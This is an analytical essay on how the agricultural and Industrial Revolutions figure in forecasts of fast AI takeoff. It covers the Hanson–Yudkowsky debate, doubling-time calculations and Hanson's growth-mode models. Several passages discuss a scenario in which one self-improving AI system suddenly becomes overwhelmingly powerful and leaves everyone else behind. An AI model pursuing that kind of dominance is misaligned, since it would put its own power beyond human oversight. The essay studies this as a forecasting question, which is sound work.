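# The Industrial Revolution as a sudden break in arguments for fast AI takeoff

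## Takeoff, growth rates and the two historical transitions

People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite two events in economic history: the adoption of farming, which began roughly 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Some argue that AI will transform the world abruptly, because each of these events brought much faster growth than ever before. Others expect a gradual change, because both events unfolded over many lifetimes and left no single group in control of the world.

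Both readings appear in accounts of Robin Hanson's views. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that he expected a break "more dramatic than those brought on by the agricultural and industrial revolutions", though he later noted that his own last draft said only that such a break "may" come. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had followed Hanson's arguments at the time, recalled him in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) as the man who thought AI would arrive gradually, as farming and industry did. The two descriptions are compatible because Hanson expected growth to speed up enormously and many firms and countries to share in it. His opponent Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that one machine might pull far ahead of everyone else in a short time, but he mostly regarded farming and industry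 as poor guides to that event. Hanson relied most on the historical comparison, and he was arguing against this most sudden outcome.

### What people mean by takeoff

Some writers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and others for the period in which AI sharply raises economic growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, still used the term in *Automating AI Research* (2026), to describe AI research getting closer to running end to end without people.

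A discontinuous takeoff, often called a fast takeoff, breaks sharply from the preceding trend and leaves little time to react. In a continuous takeoff, each stage follows a slightly weaker one. A continuous takeoff can still be very quick by past standards, since AI could spend only a few months at each intermediate level of ability.

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post, collects about a dozen attempts to quantify takeoff, which have little in common. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time it takes to go from human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles,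 and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Even the slow version requires growth of about 19% a year over those four years, which the world economy has never achieved. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. If a new machine reaches a level that the old trend would have reached only fifty years later, that is a fifty-year discontinuity.

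The 2008 debaters used "foom" for a narrower idea, that of one AI system improving itself very rapidly from weak to dominant. "Hard takeoff" means much the same. The term implies both that the change is very fast and that it happens inside one system while the rest of the world falls behind. Hanson roughly accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

Yudkowsky proposed that foom would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. A mild version already happens when engineers use computers to design better computers. Eric Drexler, another writer on advanced AI, therefore treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself with almost no outside help. Foom requires something close to the latter.

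The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the underlying idea long before the 2008 debate, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, calls this the basic argument of the field.

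Good's argument gives the direction of change but not its speed. It leaves open whether each generation of machines would need a week or fifty years to design the next, and whether the improvements would shrink as designers use up the easy ones. It is also about machine intelligence rather than economic growth. Yudkowsky (2013) stresses this difference in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and illustrates it with a model that Hanson published in 1998. In that model, computers run copies of scanned human brains, the copies do skilled work, and the doubling time of world output falls to months, though no machine is smarter than a human. The history of farming and industry is most directly relevant to economic speed-ups like this one. Much of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether that history can also inform a forecast of Good's intelligence explosion.

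### Doubling times and world product

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and grows at 2% a year. After one year it produces 102 units, and after two years 104.04, because the second year's 2% applies to the extra 2 units as well. After 35 years it produces almost exactly 200, and after 70 years 400. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double at its current rate, is therefore about 35 years. The exact formula for a yearly growth rate *g* is

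doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*),

which for 2% gives 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35. For low rates a shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage.

Doubling times make it easier to compare periods whose growth rates differ by factors of a hundred or more. Estimates of the world economy's current doubling time vary. Hanson put it at about 15 years in his 2008 article, or 4.7% growth a year, while Alexander uses about 25 years, or 2.8%.

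On an ordinary scale, a graph of steady exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upward near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. This can look like a sudden break even though the percentage growth rate never changed. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, steady exponential growth is a straight line and a change in the growth rate is a bend. Hanson's "growth modes", long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, would be straight stretches on such a graph. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the line curves upward throughout.

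These graphs usually show world product, an estimate of the value of everything people produce in a year. In 2008 it was about 50 trillion US dollars. For recent decades, economists can add up national statistics. Angus Maddison, an economic historian at the University of Groningen, plotted such figures for 1950 to 2003. Bradford DeLong, at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the estimates back 7,000 years, to a time when nobody recorded prices or output.

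Researchers infer output in such early periods from estimates of population, assuming that people on average produced little more than they needed to stay alive. This reasoning is associated with the eighteenth-century economist Thomas Malthus. In this account, when harvests improved, more children survived, and the larger population consumed the gain until income per person was back near its old level. If that is right, total output rose roughly in step with population. For the era before farming, Hanson uses population itself as the measure of output. In his figures, it rises from about 10,000 early humans to about 4 million over some two million years.

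An estimate that world product doubled in some stretch of prehistory is nearly an estimate that the population doubled. Any error in the population figures carries over to it, and it would miss any lasting rise in living standards. The growth rates at issue are also for total output, as Ben Garfinkel states explicitly in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a critical review of the long-run evidence. A world with twice as many equally poor people has twice the output. Long averages also hide declines, such as the fall in world product between 1100 and 1300 in the series that Daniel Kokotajlo examined for the research project AI Impacts.

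### From foraging to farming, and from farming to industry

For most of their history, humans hunted and gathered, usually in small groups that moved with their food. After the last Ice Age ended, about 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world independently began to grow plants and keep animals. In the Fertile Crescent of West Asia, where farming took hold between about 10,000 and 8000 BCE, they grew wheat, barley, lentils, peas, chickpeas and flax, and herded sheep and goats. People in New Guinea were farming perhaps as early as 8000 BCE. Cultivated land could feed more people than the same land left wild, and stored grain could feed a village until the next harvest. Settlements grew, and some people could specialise in crafts, trade or government. Individual farmers did not necessarily live better than foragers, because their diets narrowed to a few staple crops, and parasites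 and disease spread more easily among people who lived close to their animals and waste. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe named the change the Neolithic Revolution in 1936. Archaeologists dispute how long it took.

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Manufacturers moved spinning, and later weaving, from cottages into factories. Ironmakers switched from charcoal to coke, and steam engines turned coal into power for pumps, mills and eventually railways. Much of Western Europe and the United States industrialised during the nineteenth century, and large parts of Asia during the twentieth. As countries industrialised, workers left farming. In *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2023) model this change as a shift between two ways of producing the same good. In the older way, which they identify with agriculture,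 each extra worker adds less than the one before, as when more people work a fixed amount of land. In the newer way, doubling both workers and equipment doubles output. Their model implies that farming's share of employment falls at a constant rate during the transition, so fairly recent employment figures are enough to estimate when it began. Unlike earlier growth, industrial growth eventually raised output faster than population, and ordinary people became much richer. Economic historians disagree about when the acceleration began.

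### The 2008 debate

The argument over what these events imply for AI developed on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning for which Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote. Yudkowsky was a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Their main exchange ran through late 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. According to LessWrong, a forum that now hosts many of Yudkowsky's posts, the two debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI then published the collected posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with a transcript of the 2011 event, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

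The debate grew out of Hanson's complaint about a special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. The issue, which included an article by Hanson, was about the "singularity", a loose term for the upheaval that advanced machine intelligence might bring. After reading the whole issue, Hanson was saddened that opponents rarely engaged with one another. He offered to engage others more directly, though he feared he was too low in status to be worth their trouble.

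On 20 June 2008 Hanson published *Outside View of Singularity*. An outside view is a forecast based on similar past cases, without modelling the details of the present one, and Hanson's cases included farming and industry. Yudkowsky's next post was a parable in which Plato insists that outside views always win, and so concludes that death is just like sleep. Hanson took this as a reply to him, and in *Parsing The Parable* he protested that he had never claimed his outside view was the only one or the best one. He said that inside and outside views typically have roughly comparable value.

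Hanson and Yudkowsky also talked at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky later admitted that this surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers.

By 18 November Hanson had listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Both expected that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and both thought that long-term historical trends were suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". Their largest disagreement, as Hanson saw it, was over the chance that a single AI, programmed by hand rather than copied from a human brain, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above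 10%.

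## What "sudden" means when eras grow at different speeds

Scott Alexander and Robin Hanson describe industrialisation in nearly opposite terms. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander, who remembered Hanson as a gradualist about AI, describes a chain of inventions, from mechanical gears to steam engines to railways, in which each made the next possible and no single moment stands out. But in *A History Of Foom*, Hanson counted humans, farming and industry as the few known cases of "sudden permanent increases in capacity growth rates". In IEEE Spectrum, he called such transitions "abrupt, seemingly unheralded". A 2010 post on the economics website Econlib also describes him as expecting growth to jump abruptly to a pace that people today would find extraordinary.

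Hanson and Alexander mostly agree about dates. Hanson allows a few centuries for the Industrial Revolution and a few millennia for the transition to farming, which is no faster than Alexander's account. But Alexander measures the change in ordinary years, while Hanson compares it with the growth that came before, so a couple of centuries counts as short if the earlier economy took 900 years to double.

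For AI, it matters a great deal whether we measure a transition in years or relative to the economy's doubling time, which is now 15 to 25 years. A transition as quick as the Industrial Revolution by Hanson's relative measure would now take only a few years. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he gave the next one "a few years at most". Alexander says Yudkowsky expects somewhere between a few hours and a few years, so Hanson, the supposed gradualist, overlaps with Yudkowsky on duration.

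### Four meanings of the word

People sometimes use "sudden" to mean a jump in the level of output. Suppose an economy that grows at 2% a year doubles its output in one year, then goes back to growing at 2%. On a logarithmic graph, the line has a step with the same slope on both sides. Many people imagine sudden AI this way, as a machine that can do very little one month and nearly everything the next. Hanson, by contrast, wrote in *Outside View of Singularity* that the next transition "would change the growth rate rather than capabilities directly".

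Someone living through a sudden break in the growth rate might not notice it at first. Suppose the doubling time fell overnight from 900 years to 15. Annual growth would rise from about 0.08% to 4.7%, and a farmer might attribute the first year's extra output to good weather. Output would double in 15 years and be about a thousand times higher after 150. So even an instantaneous break in the growth rate involves no jump in output, although the economy soon leaves its old trend far behind. On a logarithmic graph of output, the break appears as a corner rather than a step, and in real data the corner is always somewhat rounded.

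"Sudden" can also describe a regime change, meaning a change in the process that produces growth, which can happen long before the overall growth rate changes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) notes that people who lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have multiplied exponentially for several millennia before about 5000 BCE, when they became numerous enough to determine the growth rate of the world population. He sees a possible parallel in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled roughly every 15 years since about 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. Science may therefore have been growing at the modern rate while it was still too small to affect world product, though Hanson considers this only weak evidence.

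Technology can also change enormously without changing the growth rate. Hanson noted in IEEE Spectrum that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular invention noticeably changed the figures. A change in the growth rate is therefore poor evidence about when the underlying process changed, or whether it changed at all. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a forum post, accepts farming as a fairly clear shift of this kind but finds industry less clear, because it had no single cause and European incomes were already rising in the centuries before it. Hanson does propose causes for both in *A History Of Foom*. He attributes the growth of farming to long-range trade routes, along which domesticated seeds and animals could travel. He attributes the growth of industry to networks of specialists who reported their trials to one another through journals and meetings,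 beginning with farmers who tested what grew best. Both the trade routes and the networks took time to spread.

Hanson usually calls a transition sudden if it is short relative to the time the economy previously took to double, so even a change that takes four thousand years can be sudden. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he observes that each transition so far took less than one earlier doubling time. Anyone who had extended the old trend across such a period would have expected output to less than double, and would have been badly wrong.

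### Hanson's model of the growth modes

In the same 1998 paper, which he revised in 2000, Hanson tried to describe two million years of world product with a few steady growth rates. He started with DeLong's estimates but replaced the oldest, which came from speculation published in 1960, with two newer population figures. One is for two million years ago and rests on genetic evidence, and the other is about half a million people around 750,000 BCE. The finished series has 54 points and expresses world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence. Only two points are older than 10,000 BCE, so the growth rate for the foraging era is fitted to three points, including the one at 10,000 BCE.

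Hanson's first model treats world product as the sum of sectors that each grow exponentially and independently. For example, an old sector might double every 860 years and a new one, tiny at first, every 15 years. The total grows at about the old rate while the new sector is small, and at about the new rate once that sector is much larger than the old one. Hanson chose the sizes and growth rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so that a 10% error counts equally in prehistory and in 1950. With four sectors the average error was 1.8%, and with three the fit was visibly worse.

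Hanson could easily name three of the four growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The other doubles every 58 years, dominates from 1730 to 1903, and matches no obvious era. He suspected that the fit required it only because a plain sum of modes makes transitions too quick. The arithmetic supports this suspicion. If a sector doubling every 15 years had taken over directly from one doubling every 860 years, the growth rate would have gone through the middle 80% of its rise in a little under a century, which is faster than it actually did.

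His second model therefore lets each transition be as sharp or as gradual as the data require. It combines an old sector *x* and a new sector *y* in a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

total = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When the power *a* is 1, the total is the sum of the two sectors. When *a* is very large, the total equals the larger sector, and growth switches at once from the old rate to the new. The growth rate of the total is always an average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*, so *a* determines how fast the weight shifts to the new sector. Hanson's fit gave a power of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. When the new sector is ten times the size of the old one, its growth rate has more than 99% of the weight with a power of 2.4, but only 55% with a power of 0.094.

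| Growth mode | Plain sum: doubling time | Dominant from | CES: doubling time | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A power above 1 means that the two sectors mostly substitute for each other, and a power below 1 means that they complement each other. Hanson found it plausible that farming substituted for hunting and that industry complemented farming. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so more of one meant less of the other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming. He concluded that the transition to farming was sharp and the transition to industry was smoother.

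The industrial transition was "smoother" than the farming transition only relative to the eras on either side of it. In years, it was faster. With the fitted values, the growth rate takes about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate, and about 430 years to cover the same stretch between farming and industry. But those 430 years span nearly seventy doublings at the new doubling time of 6.3 years, while the farming transition lasted fewer than three doublings at its own new rate. The industrial transition also took almost half of the previous era's doubling time, compared with about a hundredth for farming. Hanson's later statement in IEEE Spectrum that each switch took "much less time" than the previous era had needed to double therefore fits farming much better than industry.

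The 6.3-year figure has not fit later data well. In the CES version, the industrial mode does not overtake the old one until 2020, and growth should still be rising. The fitted values imply growth of about 3.7% a year in 1950, 5.2% in 2003 and 5.7% in 2020. But Hanson reported in 2008 that Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003 offered little support for a recent acceleration, and he used 15 years as the settled doubling time of the industrial era. Alexander's figure for 2022, about 25 years, is even further from the model's prediction. The 2020 crossover also makes the modes' names misleading, as Hanson acknowledged, because much of the modern economy outside farming would have to count as part of the old mode.

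The finding about smoothness does not depend on this figure. The plain sum, which settles at 15 years, also needed an intermediate stage between farming and industry but not between hunting and farming. It is less certain that the farming transition was sharp, because with so few early data points, a gradual speed-up among the last foragers would be hard to detect.

Hanson also tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the next century with what happened. World product grew 37-fold. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the CES version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial crossover around 2060. The CES version's estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates, which makes them less useful for working out how long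 a transition lasted.

The statistical case for preferring the CES version is weak. The CES version has as many parameters as the four-part sum, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller. A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* lists Hanson's paper among several works that never systematically address how to measure the quality of a fit. The choice of measure matters because Hanson's largest errors came from swings in world product that lasted 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring data points are likely to err in the same direction, so the 54 points carry less information than 54 independent ones would.

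David Roodman, who has fitted his own models to long-run growth, has a different objection to the plain sum. Taken literally, it implies that every later mode of growth already existed in some tiny form two million years ago, because an exponential is never zero. The industrial sector would have been smaller than one person's output for nearly all of that time, since halving it every 15 years going back from 1903 takes it below that level within about five centuries. Hanson's paper suggests a more reasonable account, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But neither of his formulas includes such a threshold. They describe the bend in the data without explaining what caused it.

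### Dividing a transition by the old doubling time

To illustrate Hanson's relative measure with round numbers, suppose that output doubled every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era, and that the transition between them took 150 years, close to the 173 years between 1730 and 1903 in the plain-sum model. The transition then took a sixth of the farming era's doubling time. Someone in 1700 who trusted the old trend would have expected output to grow by about 12% over those 150 years. At the industrial rate, output would double ten times in the same period. The transition was therefore fast relative to growth in the farming era but slow relative to growth in the industrial era. A transition that took a sixth of today's 15-year doubling time would last two and a half years.

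Suppose the population doubled every 250,000 years in the foraging era and the transition to farming took 4,000 years. The transition then lasted less than a sixtieth of the old doubling time, and the old trend would have added only about 1% to the population in that period. At the new rate, 4,000 years is about four and a half doublings. The same fraction of a 15-year doubling time is about three months.

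How sudden a transition looks depends on the dates chosen for its start and end. Historians can date the start of the farming transition to the first cultivated plants or to the first regions that relied on them, and its end to when farmers outnumbered foragers or when world growth settled at its new rate. In the following table, the assumed length varies and the doubling times stay fixed.

| Transition | Assumed length | Share of an old doubling | Doublings at the new rate | Same share of 15 years |
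|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1,000 years | 1/250 | 1.1 | 3 weeks |
| Farming | 4,000 years | 1/62 | 4.4 | 3 months |
| Farming | 8,000 years | 1/31 | 8.9 | 6 months |
| Industry | 80 years | 1/11 | 5.3 | 16 months |
| Industry | 150 years | 1/6 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| Industry | 300 years | 1/3 | 20 | 5 years |

The results run from three weeks to five years, and the ranges from the two precedents do not overlap. All of them are short in human terms, but the original transitions were not. At 25 years to a generation, a 4,000-year transition to farming took about 160 generations, and a 150-year transition to industry took six. Doubling times in both earlier eras were far longer than a lifetime, so a transition could be brief by Hanson's measure and still outlast the people living through it. With a doubling time of 15 years, any transition shorter than one doubling would end before a child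 born at its start finished school.

The doubling times are uncertain too. The 250,000-year figure is an average over two million years, and the last foragers may have been multiplying faster than their ancestors. If they were doubling every 25,000 years, a 4,000-year transition would be equivalent to about two and a half years today instead of three months, and the transition to farming would look no more abrupt than the transition to industry. The present doubling time matters less. Using Alexander's 25 years instead of Hanson's 15 gives about four years for the industrial example and about five months for the farming example.

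Hanson's estimate of how long the next transition will last has grown. In 2008 it was a few years at most. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he expected the economy to reach a doubling time of a month or less within five years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes a more recent post in which he wrote that the transition would last "roughly a decade". A decade is two-thirds of a 15-year doubling time. An equally gradual Industrial Revolution would have lasted 600 years.

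## The argument from past transitions to a fast AI takeoff

Hanson's estimates of how long the next transition will last all assume that it will resemble the earlier ones. The argument behind them has five steps:

1. The world's growth rate has risen enormously at least twice, with farming and with industry.
2. Each rise was short compared with the time the economy had previously taken to double.
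3. People living beforehand had little warning.
4. Advanced AI could be a change of a comparable kind.
5. A similarly abrupt rise in growth is therefore plausible.

Hanson's two articles of June 2008 contain all five, though he never listed them. Archaeologists and economic historians dispute how short the two rises were. Hanson said much less about the lack of warning. In *Outside View of Singularity* he wrote that the faster growth modes appeared "with little warning", but he cited nobody who lived through the period before one. Nobody tracked world output from year to year before the twentieth century, so people may have missed signs that a modern statistician would catch.

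AI would hardly arrive unannounced in the same way. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people have expected machines to match human intelligence since the 1940s, usually in about twenty years' time. But there might still be very little warning in output figures. In an example from Hanson's 1998 paper, a new growth mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for instance from 4.7% to 5.0%. The effect the year before is less than 0.4%. An ordinary boom could easily hide a change of that size. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

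### Why Hanson put AI in the same class as farming and industry

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson identified AI as a possible cause of the next transition mostly by ruling out alternatives. Repeated improvements to one of an economy's many parts benefit the whole less and less. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of a rich country's economy. Even radical nanotechnology, he thought, would do little more than lower the cost of the equipment used in manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US output. Human labour is the exception, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. A machine that could replace most workers would affect nearly every part of the economy at once.

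He guessed that the best chance of building such a machine within a century was to run a copy of a scanned human brain on a computer. Economic growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories could produce machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, which by itself "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so labour would become cheaper at that faster pace. And a faster-growing economy would put more money into improving computers. None of this requires the machines' abilities to improve suddenly.

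None of this reasoning depends on the agricultural or industrial revolutions. It also implies slower growth than the pattern of past transitions, from which Hanson derived his forecast that the economy would double in weeks. The only effect he quantified in the article multiplies growth by two to four, and his 1998 paper cites formal models in which computers replace most labour and the economy doubles in "a year or so, or even much less".

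### Three conclusions and what each one needs

People draw at least three conclusions from this history, and the evidence supports them very unequally.

One version of the argument is that growth could jump again. A single past jump shows that jumps can happen, so the small number of cases does not matter much here. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes roughly this claim. It finds it unclear how much weight past trends deserve, but concludes that extrapolating them is at least consistent with extreme increases in growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, which Tom Davidson wrote when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, calls a similar argument the "ignorance perspective". Growth has risen a great deal over history, and economists do not fully understand why, so it would be strange to rule out another rise. This version does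 not require AI to resemble farming or industry. It does require that the economy is not close to some fundamental limit, and Hanson's 1998 paper explicitly leaves open that it might be. Arguing that the next rise will be abrupt as well as large also requires the earlier rises to have been short.

A second conclusion is that the next jump will have a particular speed, such as a doubling time of two weeks. Besides the five steps, this requires the sizes and durations of the jumps to be similar across cases, so that past values can be used to estimate new ones. Hanson made this assumption openly in 1998, treating each speed-up as a random draw from a distribution that stays the same over time. The only support he offered for a fixed distribution was the rough regularity of the few values he had.

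Others fear that a single project could outrun everyone else. The five steps don't address this, because world product adds up everybody's output and would rise the same way whether one laboratory or a million firms produced the gain. To support this fear, the argument would also need the premise that a leader could keep its advances from spreading long enough to pull away. One commenter under *Outside View of Singularity* suggested that this could happen with AI because a developer can keep code on its own servers, whereas rivals could easily copy farming and industrial techniques. Hanson used the same historical cases to argue the opposite, that first movers have gained less with each transition. Yudkowsky's case for a single winner rests on self-improvement rather than growth rates.

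### Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of weeks

Hanson calculates in IEEE Spectrum that growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and about 60 times as fast with industry. If the next transition follows the same pattern, the economy, which now doubles in about 15 years, would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. In the two years after that, it might grow a million-fold. A transition as quick as the one to farming would be even more sudden.

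The stated range does not quite follow from the stated inputs. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. A one-week doubling time would require growth to speed up nearly 800-fold. The range does fit the 6.3-year doubling time from the CES version of his model, which gives 9 to 38 days when divided by the same factors, but the world economy has not reached a 6.3-year doubling time.

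Hanson's other attempts, all from the same history, spread much more widely:

| Hanson's forecast | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Mailing-list post, June 1998 | 1 month to 4 years |
| Growth-mode paper, plain sum | About 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |
| Growth-mode paper, CES | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| *Outside View of Singularity*, 2008 | 1 week to 1 month |

The mailing-list post, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, was an announcement a few lines long. The paper lists a separate value for each past speed-up. In the CES version, the three speed-ups are all between about 150-fold and 240-fold, and Hanson called the outcome "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the plain sum, which fits the data almost as well, they range from less than 4-fold to more than 270-fold. The agreement between the speed-ups therefore depends on which formula he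 used to join the eras.

He estimated the date of the next transition by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. By his 2008 figures, it doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and had already doubled ten times in the industrial era. By that count, another transition was overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the transition would come around 2075. The CES version of his model had produced two sample dates, 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

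Hanson was fairly modest about this argument. In his later revision of the paper's abstract, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode within a century. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that people would be fools to confidently expect every pattern to continue, though he also thought it foolish to ignore the patterns.

Hanson put a number on his doubt during his debate with Yudkowsky that November. Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the sequence of exponentials did not continue, or if the next one turned out too fast, too slow or not exponential at all. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue "roughly as it has", which would be "one or two bits of surprise" for him. Since he gave the pattern at least an even chance of holding, but a single suddenly dominant AI less than a 1% chance, he evidently thought the world could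 well see a doubling time of weeks without one.

### How much Bostrom and Karnofsky rest on history

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with the growth modes, and readers could easily take them for the foundation of the book. He writes that early in human prehistory, it took about a million years for productive capacity to grow enough to support an extra million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BCE this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. He then gives Hanson's CES doubling times and calculates that another step of similar size would make the world economy double about every two weeks.

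The ninety-minute figure makes the acceleration look larger than it was. Two centuries is more than a million times as long as ninety minutes, but between the farming and industrial eras the doubling time shrank by a factor of only 60 to 144, depending on which doubling time is used for industry. The rest of the difference comes from the size of the economy, since a larger economy adds a fixed amount of output sooner than a small one growing at the same percentage rate. The two-week figure starts from the 6.3-year doubling time, although Bostrom mentions that the world is not yet growing that fast.

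"We do not place much weight on this observation," he writes on the chapter's first page. A little later he adds that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously need not rely on fitting curves to past growth, because there are "stronger reasons". He does point out that people in earlier eras might have found today's growth just as preposterous as doubling in two weeks seems now. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the idea as absurd, but it doesn't make any particular growth rate likely.

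Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, relies more on history. His series of essays argues that this may be the most important century in human history, partly because past growth seems to fit a pattern of acceleration driven by a feedback loop between people, ideas and output. *A note on historical economic growth* considers what would happen to his argument if better data contradicted that pattern. His best guess is that the fit is reasonable but ambiguous, though he says he is far from confident.

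If the fit failed, he would fall back on Hanson's growth modes, which also imply a dramatic acceleration this century. But he sees no very strong reason to expect the timing or speed of the modes to follow any particular pattern, and he regards Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess of what happens if they are regular. His theoretical argument that automating research and production would lead to explosive growth would hold either way, though the whole case would be weaker by "some amount".

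Karnofsky also uses history to answer critics who say that growth has been constant for so long that predicting a break requires extraordinary evidence. He replies that growth has not been constant over longer periods. This reply works whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through a series of separate modes, although he thinks it is a bit weaker in the second case. Davidson makes much the same point about the modern record in the Open Philanthropy version of his report, where he argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough evidence to dismiss another increase. The past transitions seem most useful as a reason to consider the specific arguments about AI, which must then be judged on their own merits.

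### Comparisons with the Industrial Revolution in 2025 and 2026

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They use history as a thought experiment to illustrate how human institutions would struggle to keep up. If everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 had happened in ten years, people would have landed on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

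Their reasons for expecting the speed-up come from AI itself. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends they describe, the research effort that AI systems could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, as models became more efficient and companies bought more computers to run them. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, total research effort must start growing much faster.

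They then estimate how much research a tenfold speed-up would take. Ten times the researchers would not produce ten times the progress for long, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. With both effects included, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, in which AI does not speed up its own improvement, effort still grows five-fold a year, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would reduce this, but not by enough to prevent a century of progress in a decade.

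MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for a break as well as great speed, since the growth rate of research effort jumps once AI catches up with people. The break they describe is a tenfold increase in the pace of technology, whereas Hanson had the growth of world product speeding up by a factor of 60 to 250. They also draw on different historical evidence from Hanson, using estimates of how much research it took to sustain progress between 1930 and 2015, so their calculation would be unchanged if the Industrial Revolution had taken three times as long.

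Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the comparison more often than anyone else in the industry. In August 2025 he told *The Guardian* that AI would bring change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and "maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025). In April 2026 he said the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and added, "So unfolding over a decade instead of a century" (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). He repeated the comparison in a conversation reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity".

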